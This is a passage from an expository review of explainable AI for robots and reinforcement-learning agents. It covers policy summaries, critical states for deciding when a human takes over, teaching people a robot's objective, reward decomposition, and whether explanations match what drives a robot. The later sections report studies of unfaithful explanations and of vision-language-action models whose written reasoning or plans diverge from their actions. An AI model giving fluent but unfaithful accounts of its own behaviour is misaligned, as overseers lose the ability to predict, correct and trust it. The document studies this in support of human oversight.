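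A rule also leaves out why the policy prefers one action to another. "I take the back corridor when the front corridor is wet" could describe a robot that avoids water to protect its wheels or one whose programmer simply wrote that rule. The counterfactual answer about frustration likewise gives the threshold of 0.7 but not what the designer weighed in choosing it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) presents a method for explaining these preferences in robots that plan with several explicit goals. It compares the chosen policy with alternatives that do better on some goals and worse on others, and reports the gains and losses in a fixed template. The delivery robot might say, "I could save four steps by taking the front corridor, but I would cross two wet cells." A manager can work out from this that the robot treats crossing a wet cell as at least as bad as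 taking two extra steps.

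## Showing a policy through selected examples

Software can show the robot acting in a few well-chosen situations and let viewers infer the rest of its policy. This needs no predicates, unlike describing the policy in words, and it spares viewers hours of uneventful footage. But they see only a tiny part of the policy, so what they learn depends heavily on which situations the software picks.

### Clips of important moments

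Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their method to the videos that sports scouts put together from a player's best games, except that their clips should include failures too. The method applies to any agent, meaning a robot or program that acts, that has estimates of its action values. An *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total future score that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

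I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose the delivery robot again has *w* = 3 and passes an open staircase four steps before room 12. Falling down the stairs subtracts 50 points and ends the trip.

| State | Action values | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the post room on a dry day | Front corridor −6, back corridor −10 | 4 |
| Leaving the post room when the front corridor has two wet cells | Front corridor −12, back corridor −10 | 2 |
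| Beside the staircase | Carry on −4, turn onto the stairs −51 | 47 |

A two-clip summary will show the robot passing the staircase in one clip and taking the front corridor on a dry day in the other. It will leave out the wet day, the only one of the three states that would prepare the office manager for a detour. The two routes have similar scores on that day, so the formula ranks the state low because the choice makes little difference to the robot's total. Yet close choices reveal the most about how a robot weighs water against distance.

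In Amir and Amir's experiments, the software ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 steps. Whenever it found a moment more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced that one. It left a gap of 50 steps between moments so the clips would not overlap.

The most important states may all look alike. If the delivery robot passed a second staircase, that state would also score 47 and replace the corridor choice in the summary. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. The second staircase would then be compared with the first, and the corridor choice would stay. The wet day would probably still be left out, because the most similar state is the same choice on a dry day, which scores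 higher.

Amir and Amir tested the method with three agents that had trained on the video game Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each right choice.

In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a right choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were misleading, perhaps because the best agent seemed to take more risks early. In the second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with the diverse version. The diverse version clearly beat the plain one only for the two weakest agents, the hardest pair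 to tell apart. Its summary of the weaker one included a clip of a ghost catching the agent.

People's confidence didn't reliably show whether they were right. For one pair of agents in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Choosing the better player is also easier than predicting what an agent will do, since a viewer may notice that one agent catches more ghosts without knowing which way it will turn next.

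### Rare moments and wrong values

The importance score does not depend on how often a state occurs. Five clips of narrow escapes could make a robot look reckless even if it has only one a month. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers do not give single events too much weight.

A more serious problem is that the score relies on the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. If the delivery robot never fell down the stairs in training, it may assign nearly the same value to carrying on and to turning onto the stairs. The staircase would then score close to zero, and the summary would leave out the situation the manager most needs to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the values of several agents to reduce this risk.

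In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) had a related problem when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural networks. Their version of Pac-Man had nine actions, some of which did the same thing, and two of their three agents hardly used certain actions. The estimated values of those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the gap in value between the best and worst actions meaningless. The researchers used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead.

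*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds other criteria besides large value gaps and can also show sequences of relevant states. According to Huber and colleagues, summaries based on a variety of such criteria have helped people identify where an agent spends its time and where it needs more training.

### Knowing when to take over

A person who supervises a robot needs to know when to step in. For this purpose, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show users the robot's *critical states*, in which it strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. They define these states in two ways. The first uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible actions. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold. The second uses action values, and a state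 is critical if

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold

For the delivery robot, this difference is 23.5 beside the staircase, 2 in the post room on a dry day and 1 on a wet day. With a threshold of 10, only the staircase is critical.

The entropy test fails for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, because every state then looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a bonus for acting randomly, so that a policy strongly favors one action only where the choice matters. They still found the test based on action values more reliable.

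Before riding in a self-driving car, for example, a passenger could look at the states the car treats as critical. If the car does the wrong thing in one of them, the passenger can refuse to ride. A passenger who accepts the car should later take over in any situation that seems critical but was not like any of the examples. This requires the passenger to know a lot about driving and to notice what is missing from a few pictures.

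People were not very good at this in the first of two experiments, in which 72 participants judged policies for the video game Pong. The researchers made sets of critical states with at most one error each. A wrong action clearly lowered people's trust, but a missing critical state did not. Almost half of those who saw a set with no errors still said they would take control in a situation similar to one the policy had just handled correctly.

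The main experiment used two neural networks that steered a car on a simulated highway. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 and once every 640 time steps, but the second had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive, or ten random states. The software chose the critical states from different clusters so they would not all look the same. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations.

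Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. This group also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group was less inclined than the others to take over from either policy, which is an advantage only if the policies can handle the situation without help. Participants rated still images, so the experiment does not show whether they would have stepped in at the right moment on the road.

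*SPOTting the Future* (2026) presents a system that explains a traffic-light controller to an operator and labels each of the controller's decisions "trust", "watch" or "intervene". For "intervene", it also names a better signal phase and gives the reason. The operator no longer has to generalise from examples, but has to rely on the software's labels.

### Copying similar cases or inferring a goal

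Viewers have to guess what the robot does in situations they have not seen, and they can guess in different ways. A manager who has watched the delivery robot avoid two wet cells and goes by the most similar case will expect it to avoid a single wet cell too. The policy summary in words could lead to the same mistake. A manager who instead tries to infer the robot's priorities learns from the clip only that *w* is at least 2. The robot will cross a single wet cell if *w* is below 4, so this manager needs a second clip to know whether it will.

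Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested whether a summary should suit how the viewer reasons. They built computer models of two kinds of viewer. One copies the actions shown in similar states (imitation learning). The other infers an objective (inverse reinforcement learning) and then works out what an agent with that objective would do. To summarize a policy for the first model, the software repeatedly adds the example that most reduces wrong predictions about the remaining states. For the second, it picks sequences that rule out objectives under which the agent would behave differently.

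Matching the summary to the model using it made a large difference in simulations. In one task, an agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid with tiles of five colours, each colour worth a different number of points. The inferring model predicted 91% of the agent's other actions from a summary made for it, but only 20% from one made for the copying model. The copying model predicted 63% from its own summary and 24% from the other.

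Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict nine actions each and explain afterwards how they had done it. One group predicted which of two drugs a program would give to simulated HIV patients, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In this group, 78% described copying similar cases, and only one person described inferring a purpose. The group's predictions were right 45% of the time with the summary made for copying and 33% with the one made for inferring a purpose, compared with 25% for guessing.

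The other group worked on the coloured grid. In this group, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The type of summary made no difference, with 38% of predictions correct for one type and 37% for the other, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time and those who described copying 27% of the time, but these groups had only 20 and 11 people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who inferred a goal may have been more attentive.

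A designer cannot assume that everyone reads examples the same way. Neither model described people well. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it went only by the colour of the tiles. Overall, people predicted far less accurately than the computer models did with matching summaries. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a newer method that chooses examples using a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, which should work better for viewers who infer objectives than for those who copy.

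### Adding reasons to the clips

A clip of the delivery robot turning into the back corridor does not show whether it was avoiding water or a closed door. Huber and colleagues tried to supply this information with *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one only to eat "power pills", and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. They showed 133 people clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, with or without the maps.

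The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Without maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the better agent in an average of 2.1 out of three comparisons, compared with 1.6 for those who saw random clips. They were also better at naming the objects that mattered most to each agent. Adding maps did not significantly improve either result. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, but this difference may be due to chance.

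In a shorter version of the paper, Huber and colleagues suggest that the saliency maps were hard to follow in a moving video and hard for non-experts to interpret. One participant could not decide whether it was better for an agent to "look" around the board or to focus on a small area. A viewer who sees that a ghost influenced the decision still has to work out how. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) questions whether saliency maps usefully explain such agents' behaviour at all.

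*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports more success with a different addition, *reward decomposition*. The agent learns a separate action value for each part of its reward and acts on their sum. On the wet day, the delivery robot's value for the front corridor would split into −6 for steps and −6 for water, and its value for the back corridor into −10 for steps and 0 for water. A manager who saw these figures as bars next to a picture of the two corridors would know that the water caused the detour.

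Septon and colleagues asked people to rank the priorities of simulated drivers (127 participants) and Pac-Man agents (159 participants). The bars made people more accurate in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS did better than randomly chosen moments only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its priorities correctly 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with bars for randomly chosen moments. With video clips alone, they were correct 26% of the time for HIGHLIGHTS and 18% for random moments. The groups were small, and the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures overlap widely.

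Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, because the bars show an agent's priorities almost directly. Participants did not have to predict any actions, so the experiments tested their understanding of the objective more than of the policy. The bars also work only for agents whose reward has separate parts that users can understand. Participants understood the agents better with the bars, but they were no more satisfied or confident than with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

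### Comparing an old policy with a new one

Separate summaries of the old and new policies may not show users what changed after a software update. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that HIGHLIGHTS may pick similar states for two agents, and that the agents may act alike in those states even if one is much better overall. It proposes showing situations in which the agents choose different actions.

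In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested a similar idea with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with lava, and corrected its moves. The software then offered a new policy that agreed better with the corrections but was not always better overall. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side before deciding whether to accept the update: one on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept every update.

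When an update made the agent worse across 18 test boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference judged the update correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected were right only 42.0% of the time, because an update can fix the agent's behavior on one board and make it worse on others. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, but the second group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations showed the effect of their feedback.

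This result may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. To find the board with the largest difference, the software scored both policies by the same rule that determined which one was better. A system that knows this rule could reject harmful updates without asking anyone. If a robot doesn't know exactly what its user wants, the software could still look for situations where the old and new policies act differently, but some of those differences may not matter to the user.

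Users can also choose the examples themselves. In *InterPReT* (2026), a system that lets non-experts teach an agent, users pick a starting situation and watch what the agent does from there. They also get a written summary of which features the policy uses and how it connects them. The office manager could use such a system to check in advance how the delivery robot behaves on a wet day, but would first have to suspect that water makes a difference.

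## Communicating the objective itself

A manager who knows the delivery robot's objective does not have to guess which situations to check. The penalty for a wet cell, *w*, affects route choice on every wet floor, whereas a clip or a summary shows its effect only in particular places. Two simple floor plans show how much this matters.

### Two floors, one penalty

On maps A and B, the short route to room 12 takes 4 steps and crosses one wet cell, so its total penalty is 4 + *w*. The dry route takes 8 steps on map A and 12 on map B. The robot picks the route with the lower total penalty.

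| | Short, wet route | Dry route | Choice if *w* = 2 | Choice if *w* = 6 | Choice if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 4 + *w* | 8 | Through the water | Around it | Around it |
| Map B | 4 + *w* | 12 | Through the water | Through the water | Around it |

Suppose *w* is 6. On map A the robot takes the dry route, which totals 8, because the water route totals 10. Someone who watches this detour can infer only that *w* is above 4. On map B it goes through the water, because that route totals 10 and the dry route totals 12. A manager who knows that *w* is 6 can work out both routes in advance.

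A failure explanation, narrative or clip of the trip on map A would not have prepared the manager for map B. The summary "I avoid wet floors" is true on map A but false on map B. A more careful summary, such as "I avoid wet floors when the detour is short," holds on both maps, but the manager would still need to know how short, which depends on *w*.

Knowing *w* doesn't help when the robot fails to do what it is trying to do. If the gripper slips, the parcel falls whatever the value of *w*. If the camera misses the puddle on map B, a robot with *w* = 10 will drive through it. A manager who knows *w* will then predict the wrong route, and one who is still trying to infer *w* will wrongly conclude from the trip that it is below 8.

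### Examples for a viewer who infers

The HIGHLIGHTS and critical-states methods select the moments that matter most to the robot's score. Huang and colleagues instead communicate the robot's objective by choosing examples according to how much each should change a viewer's beliefs about that objective. This requires a model of how the viewer learns.

In their model, the viewer starts with a set of candidate objectives and updates the probability of each one after every example, using Bayes' rule. For the delivery robot, the update is

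new belief in *w* ∝ old belief in *w* × P(route shown | *w*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is how likely the viewer thinks the route would be if the robot had that value of *w*. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the usual roles swapped, since here a person infers the robot's objective.

Suppose the true value of *w* is 6, and the manager thinks 2, 6 and 10 are equally likely. An *exact* learner rules out every value for which the route shown would not be the best. The detour on map A rules out 2, leaving 6 and 10, each with probability one half. The trip through the water on map B then rules out 10, so the learner is certain that *w* is 6.

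The software predicts what the robot would do in each available situation and how seeing it would change the viewer's beliefs. It first picks the example that makes the true objective most probable, then keeps adding whichever example most improves on those already chosen, up to a total of ten. Here, map A and map B each raise the probability of 6 from one third to one half, while a dry floor leaves it at one third, so the software shows both maps and stops. The method is *greedy*, meaning that it never reconsiders an earlier choice. For learners who rule candidates out, the result is still close to the best possible, because an example rules out the same candidates wherever it comes in the sequence.

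Real people are unlikely to be exact, since they may not notice that one route is slightly worse than another. Huang and colleagues therefore also model *approximate* learners, who compare the route shown with the best route under each candidate objective. Some of these learners rule out a candidate only if the two routes are far enough apart. Others never rule one out completely, but multiply its probability by

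e^(−λ × *d*)

where *d* is the distance between the two routes, and a larger λ means that the learner is better at telling them apart.

One way to measure *d* is the difference in score. If *w* were 2, the detour on map A would score 2 points less than the best route. With λ = 1, the learner therefore multiplies the probability that *w* is 2 by 0.14. After both maps, the probability that *w* is 6 is 79%, and a second pair of maps with the same penalties would raise it to 96%. This repetition helps an approximate learner but not an exact one.

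Distance can also mean the average gap in space between the two paths, which suits viewers who confuse paths that look alike. A third measure depends only on the type of manoeuvre, so all ways of merging behind another car count as the same. Combining these measures with the two ways of updating gives five distinct models of approximate learners.

### Tests with a simulated car

Huang and colleagues tested these models with a simulated self-driving car whose objective had five weighted features, including distance from another car, acceleration and turning. The software could choose examples from 21,216 highway situations, each with one other car. It chose only one for the exact learner, because every candidate objective led to a slightly different path. That learner could therefore identify the right objective from a single path, which a human viewer could hardly do.

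In the first study, 161 people (excluding 30 who failed an attention check) saw examples chosen for the exact learner or for one of the five approximate learners. They then had to recognise the car's driving in six new situations. People did best with examples chosen for the learner that measures distance in space and rules candidates out. They scored higher than people who saw the exact learner's single example (p = 0.025, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good). Showing more examples did not in itself improve scores, and most of the other approximate learners did little better than the exact one.

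This result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of the five models after seeing the scores and then tested it on the same participants.

Choosing examples is worthwhile only if people learn more from them than from random ones. In a follow-up study, 28 people saw the car in eight random situations. The best model's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The exact learner's example seemed to be worse than the random ones.

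The scores also showed a pattern the models had not predicted. People did well when they had seen the car perform the right manoeuvre in that type of situation. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, someone who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume it would always merge in front. A manager who has seen only map A and concludes that the robot avoids water makes the same mistake.

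Huang and colleagues therefore added *coverage*. Once more examples would barely improve the modelled viewer's beliefs, the software adds examples of the types of manoeuvre it has not yet shown. They tested this on 53 new participants in two groups. One group saw the best model's examples with coverage and scored higher than the earlier participants who had seen random situations (p = 0.049). The other group saw one random example of each of the eight types of manoeuvre. It also scored higher than those earlier participants, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.159).

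Combining a model of the viewer with coverage may help, but the evidence is limited. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the usual significance threshold of 0.05 for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for just two would lower it to 0.025. All participants learned about the same car with the same objective, so the studies do not show whether the method would work as well for a more cautious car.

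The need for coverage also suggests that people do not learn only by inferring an objective. Huang and colleagues think viewers may first predict the type of manoeuvre and then the exact path, or may copy what they have seen. Lage and colleagues later found both copying and inferring among their participants.

### Fitting the lesson to the learner

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has tried to make such examples easier to learn from. In its studies, the robot is a shape on a grid, and abstract symbols stand for things like mud and charging stations. Participants know which features count but not how much each one counts. After watching examples, they have to draw the robot's best route on new grids.

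The researchers measure how informative an example is by the range of weights it leaves possible. Map A leaves every *w* above 4, and maps A and B together leave only values between 4 and 8. Maps on which two routes score almost the same would narrow the range further, but a viewer has to do exact sums to learn anything from them.

This may be why the most informative examples did not teach people best. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) showed 54 people two or three examples of each task before testing them. Participants who saw the most informative examples drew the best route in 61% of tests, compared with 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative. These differences were not significant, but the theory predicts the opposite order. Participants also tended to rate the most informative examples as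 the least informative.

In a second experiment with 108 people, the researchers tried *scaffolding*, starting with easy examples and moving on to harder ones. It made no difference overall, and people did just as well when the examples went from hard to easy. On the hardest tests, people who had seen only hard examples scored 46%, compared with 34% for those who had started with easy ones. Simple pictures helped more. With uncluttered grids that changed little between examples, people solved 45% of the hardest tests, compared with 31% for cluttered grids that changed a lot. But no group averaged more than 50% on these tests.

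Lee and colleagues suspected that their software was comparing the robot's route with the wrong alternatives, because it considered only routes that began with a single wrong move. On map B, for instance, one such route might have the robot step aside and then go through the water anyway, which nobody would expect. A manager who has just seen the detour on map A is more likely to expect another full detour, so the robot's actual route through the water is surprising and informative.

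In the follow-up, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the software samples objectives the viewer might have in mind and works out which route the viewer would expect under each. It then picks the example that rules out the most objectives. Among 212 participants, this raised the success rate on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, with no significant effect overall. The examples also took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have been too surprising.

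A fixed set of examples cannot help someone who misunderstands the first one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore adds short tests between the examples. The software uses a *particle filter*, a large set of guesses about what the viewer believes, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit each new example or answer. If the manager draws a detour on map B, the software can infer that the manager believes *w* is above 8. It then shows the correct route, gives a simpler example of the same point and tests the manager again.

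The researchers compared three groups of 68 people. The first saw only examples. The second also took tests and saw the correct answers. The third received the full method, which adds extra examples and tests after a mistake. The median total of examples and tests was the same in all three groups. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in score between the best route and the one the participant drew. For example, drawing the dry route on map B when *w* is 6 gives a regret of 2.

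Average regret was 0.42 with examples only, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full treatment. Only the 43% reduction from examples only to the full treatment was significant (p = 0.027), and it came mainly from the harder of the two tasks. This is the group's clearest evidence that better teaching of an objective improves prediction, although people in the full treatment had also practised drawing routes. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between conditions, so the improvement would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

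*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, changed the tests between the examples. One group drew the robot's route as before, and a second also explained their reasoning. A third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, and then drew and explained the right route. The wrong routes were common mistakes from the 2024 study. In mathematics lessons, correcting such *erroneous examples* can help students remember more in the long term.

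The study had 39 participants, of whom 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The results supported none of the thesis's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes, regret, ratings of understanding or mental load, or in how much their performance changed between the two tests. The abstract nevertheless claims that the findings suggest better retention. This claim is based on slight improvements in the second and third groups by the second test and a slight decline in the first (p = 0.590 for correct routes and 0.234 for regret). Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, so the study could have missed a real benefit, but it provides little evidence of one.

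Narayan also sorted the written explanations by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about features and their costs, and these 15 generally predicted the robot better than the others. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as inferring an objective. But the participants knew that the robot was weighing costs and rewards, which may have encouraged them to reason this way. In 2021, Lee and colleagues raised the same concern about their own instructions.

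### Stating the weights directly

If *w* is a number in the robot's software, the robot can report it. Only the ratio of the penalties matters, since a robot with penalties of 6 for a wet cell and 1 for a step behaves the same as one with penalties of 12 and 2. The delivery robot can therefore describe its whole objective by saying "I count a wet cell as six extra steps", whereas examples can only narrow *w* to a range.

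Lee and colleagues (2022) argue for examples because people may struggle to work out a robot's behaviour from numbers. This is especially likely if the objective has many features, or features that are hard to define, such as a car's aggressiveness.

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Giving people direct information about the reward worked well for both simple and complex objectives. However, people understood objectives with more features less well, and complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. The next best approach was *abstractions*, which group related features. In complex settings, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

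Understanding an objective can mean knowing its features and weights, or knowing the behaviour that follows from them. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found these two underlying components by analysing four measures of how closely a person's idea of an objective matches the robot's. The manager might know that *w* is 6 but miscount the steps on map B and predict the wrong route.

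Abstractions do not always help with both. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had software create them automatically, by looking for a grouping *Z* that maximises

I(*Y*; *Z*) − β × I(*X*; *Z*)

Here *X* is the features, *Y* is the reward, and I is the information that two variables share, in bits. The first term favours groupings that reveal the reward, and the second penalises groupings that keep a lot of detail about the features. A larger β therefore produces an explanation with fewer distinctions.

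Suppose the delivery robot also has a penalty of 3 for polished cells, and the software groups them with wet cells, which have a penalty of 6, as "slippery." The explanation becomes "I count a slippery cell as about four and a half extra steps." This is easier to remember than two numbers, but it can lead to wrong predictions. If the slippery cell on map A is polished, the short route's total is 7 and the robot takes it, but a manager who uses the average gets 8.5 and expects a detour.

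Sanneman and colleagues tested such abstractions in two settings, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both, more complex abstractions were associated with a higher workload, and people knew the reward's features and weights better when the abstraction conveyed the reward more accurately. Greater accuracy was associated with a better understanding of the robot's behaviour only in the grid setting. The researchers think this may be because the pictures in the sample-collecting setting were more complicated.

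Even people who work with reward functions can find it hard to foresee their effects. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward functions that would lead to better policies. When they saw only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than random guessing. With a score for how well each function matched the desired behaviour, the average rose to 93%. Choosing a reward for training differs from predicting what a robot that already has one will do, but both require working out behaviour from a formula.

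### Policies with no stated objective

All these methods assume the robot has an objective to communicate, which a learned policy may not have. Reinforcement learning uses a reward during training, but the finished policy may not be the best one for that reward. A neural network trained to imitate people may never have had a reward.

Software could still use IRL to look for an objective that fits the robot's behaviour, but there may not be one. Suppose an operator who hardly minds water steers the delivery robot on floors like map A, and another who hates water steers it on floors like map B. A network that imitates both will go through the water on map A and around it on map B. The first route implies that *w* is below 4 and the second that *w* is above 8, so no value fits both. A compromise of 6 would predict the wrong route on both maps. The manager would be better off with a policy summary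 that describes what the robot does on each kind of floor.

A contradiction like this can also mean that a feature is missing. If the puddle on map A were shallow and the one on map B deep, an objective that penalizes depth might explain both choices. The manager would have to know that depth matters to infer it. Huang and colleagues assume that viewers already know the relevant features and leave how to establish this for future work.

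Robots can also learn an explicit objective from people and get it wrong. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in what it has learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses explanations that name the features a robot needs more guidance on.

A vision-language-action model can easily describe its objective in words, but the description may be inaccurate. It might generate the sentence "I count a wet cell as six extra steps" even if nothing in its network corresponds to that number.

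## Whether an explanation matches what drives the robot

An explanation can be fluent and true about the world but wrong about why the robot acted. Suppose the delivery robot runs on a learned policy that turns away from glare. On a wet morning it takes the back corridor and explains, "The front corridor is wet." The floor is wet, and avoiding water is sensible, so the office manager has no reason to doubt it. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the robot was reacting to glare. The robot would also avoid a dry, polished floor in bright sunlight and drive through a puddle in the dark.

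The risk of such errors depends on how the explanation is produced. Software can generate it from the same rules that chose the action, or a second program can write it afterwards from the robot's logs. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also write out its reasoning before acting.

### Words compiled from the robot's rules

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, generate explanations directly from the rules a robot plans with. In their example, a shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one. The robot has two rules: leave with as many objects as possible, and never leave with an object it has not paid for. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the robot will not steal, however many objects it could gain. Rules of equal priority have weights, and the robot picks the plan with the lowest weighted number of violations.

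The robot buys the glasses and leaves. If a person asks why it did not bring everything, it answers that doing so would have broken more important rules. If the person wants details, it describes the plan it rejected, which was to take both objects and pay only for the watch. The person can also ask what the robot would have done if a rule had not applied.

The planner and the explanations use the same rules and priorities, so an explanation cannot cite a rule that played no part in the decision. It can still be wrong if the robot's beliefs about the world are wrong. Arnold and colleagues assume that the robot sees everything relevant and that its actions always have the expected result. If a real robot's sensor mistook floor polish for water, its planner would avoid the floor and its explanation would cite water. That explanation would be false about the floor but faithful to the robot's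 reasoning, because the mistaken belief did cause the detour.

Compiled explanations also cover only what the planner decides. Many robots combine a planner with learned components for tasks such as recognising people, and these components may have no readable rules.

### Words written from the logs

A language model can read the logs of these components and write an explanation afterwards, much as REFLECT and RONAR do. The explanation is connected to the action only through the logs. If the logs record the route and the wet floor but nothing about glare, the model will probably give the wet floor as the cause.

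HEXAR, in which Love and colleagues gave each part of a home robot its own explainer, tests whether more structure helps. A causal model explains requests for help, language models explain driving and the task planner, and a fixed template explains speech timeouts. For pizza recommendations, a standard method called LIME ranks the ingredients by their influence. HEXAR therefore mixes compiled explanations with ones written from logs.

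The researchers set up 20 situations on the real robot, so they knew the true cause of its behaviour, which is rarely possible with robots in everyday use. In one, the robot was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous driving. In others, they blocked its path or gave it a faulty plan. Three versions of each situation and three questions about each version gave 180 explanations per system. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that had the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and merged their answers.

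| | Named the true cause | Included a false statement | Named the cause with nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |
| All five explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |
| One model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |

More information did not make the explanations more accurate. When the robot was on its charger, the merged version gave the right cause but wrongly added that the plan had been incorrect. HEXAR used only one explainer per question and selected the right one in 179 of 180 cases.

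The single model performed worst on requests for help, which made up eight of the 20 situations. HEXAR used its causal model for these. The single model was competitive on driving and planning, where HEXAR also relied on language models. This suggests that much of HEXAR's advantage came from using the structure of the robot's own decision process where it was available.

Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1% of judgments. But the same team designed the explainers and the test situations, so HEXAR may do worse on faults its designers did not anticipate. All the systems used a fairly small language model that runs on a consumer graphics card, and a larger one might interpret raw logs better. The study did not test whether the explanations helped users understand the robot.

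### Reasoning written before the action

A reasoning VLA generates text and then computes its action from the text, the camera images and the instruction. So the text can influence the action, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But the action doesn't have to depend on the text, because the images and the instruction may be enough to determine it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the robot's decisions, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the robot reached them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing about a scene might help a network drive better even if the stated reasons do not determine its steering.

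A study of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, looked for a connection between the quality of a model's reasoning and the quality of its driving. An annotator compared the reasoning from two versions of the model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 driving samples, judging whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways accuracy most reliably when it also improved the reasoning. But the predicted path often improved when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not good evidence of better explanations.

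A mismatch can also arise when the reasoning is right. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) define a *faithfulness gap* as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. For example, a robot arm might write that it will pick up the soup but then pick up the cream cheese instead. In one set of familiar tasks, the plans were right every time, and most failures came from the actions.

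One remedy is to check the predicted outcome before the robot moves. The software generates ten possible action sequences, simulates each one and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the final image matches the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. It completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks this way, but only 45% when the background and camera angle changed.

These are success rates, so they measure the gap only indirectly. The simulator also predicted outcomes far more accurately than a real robot could. The check makes the plan a better forecast of the robot's actions without making it their cause. If the network ignored its plan and produced ten varied actions, the software could still pick one that happened to match the plan.

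### Cutting and changing the words

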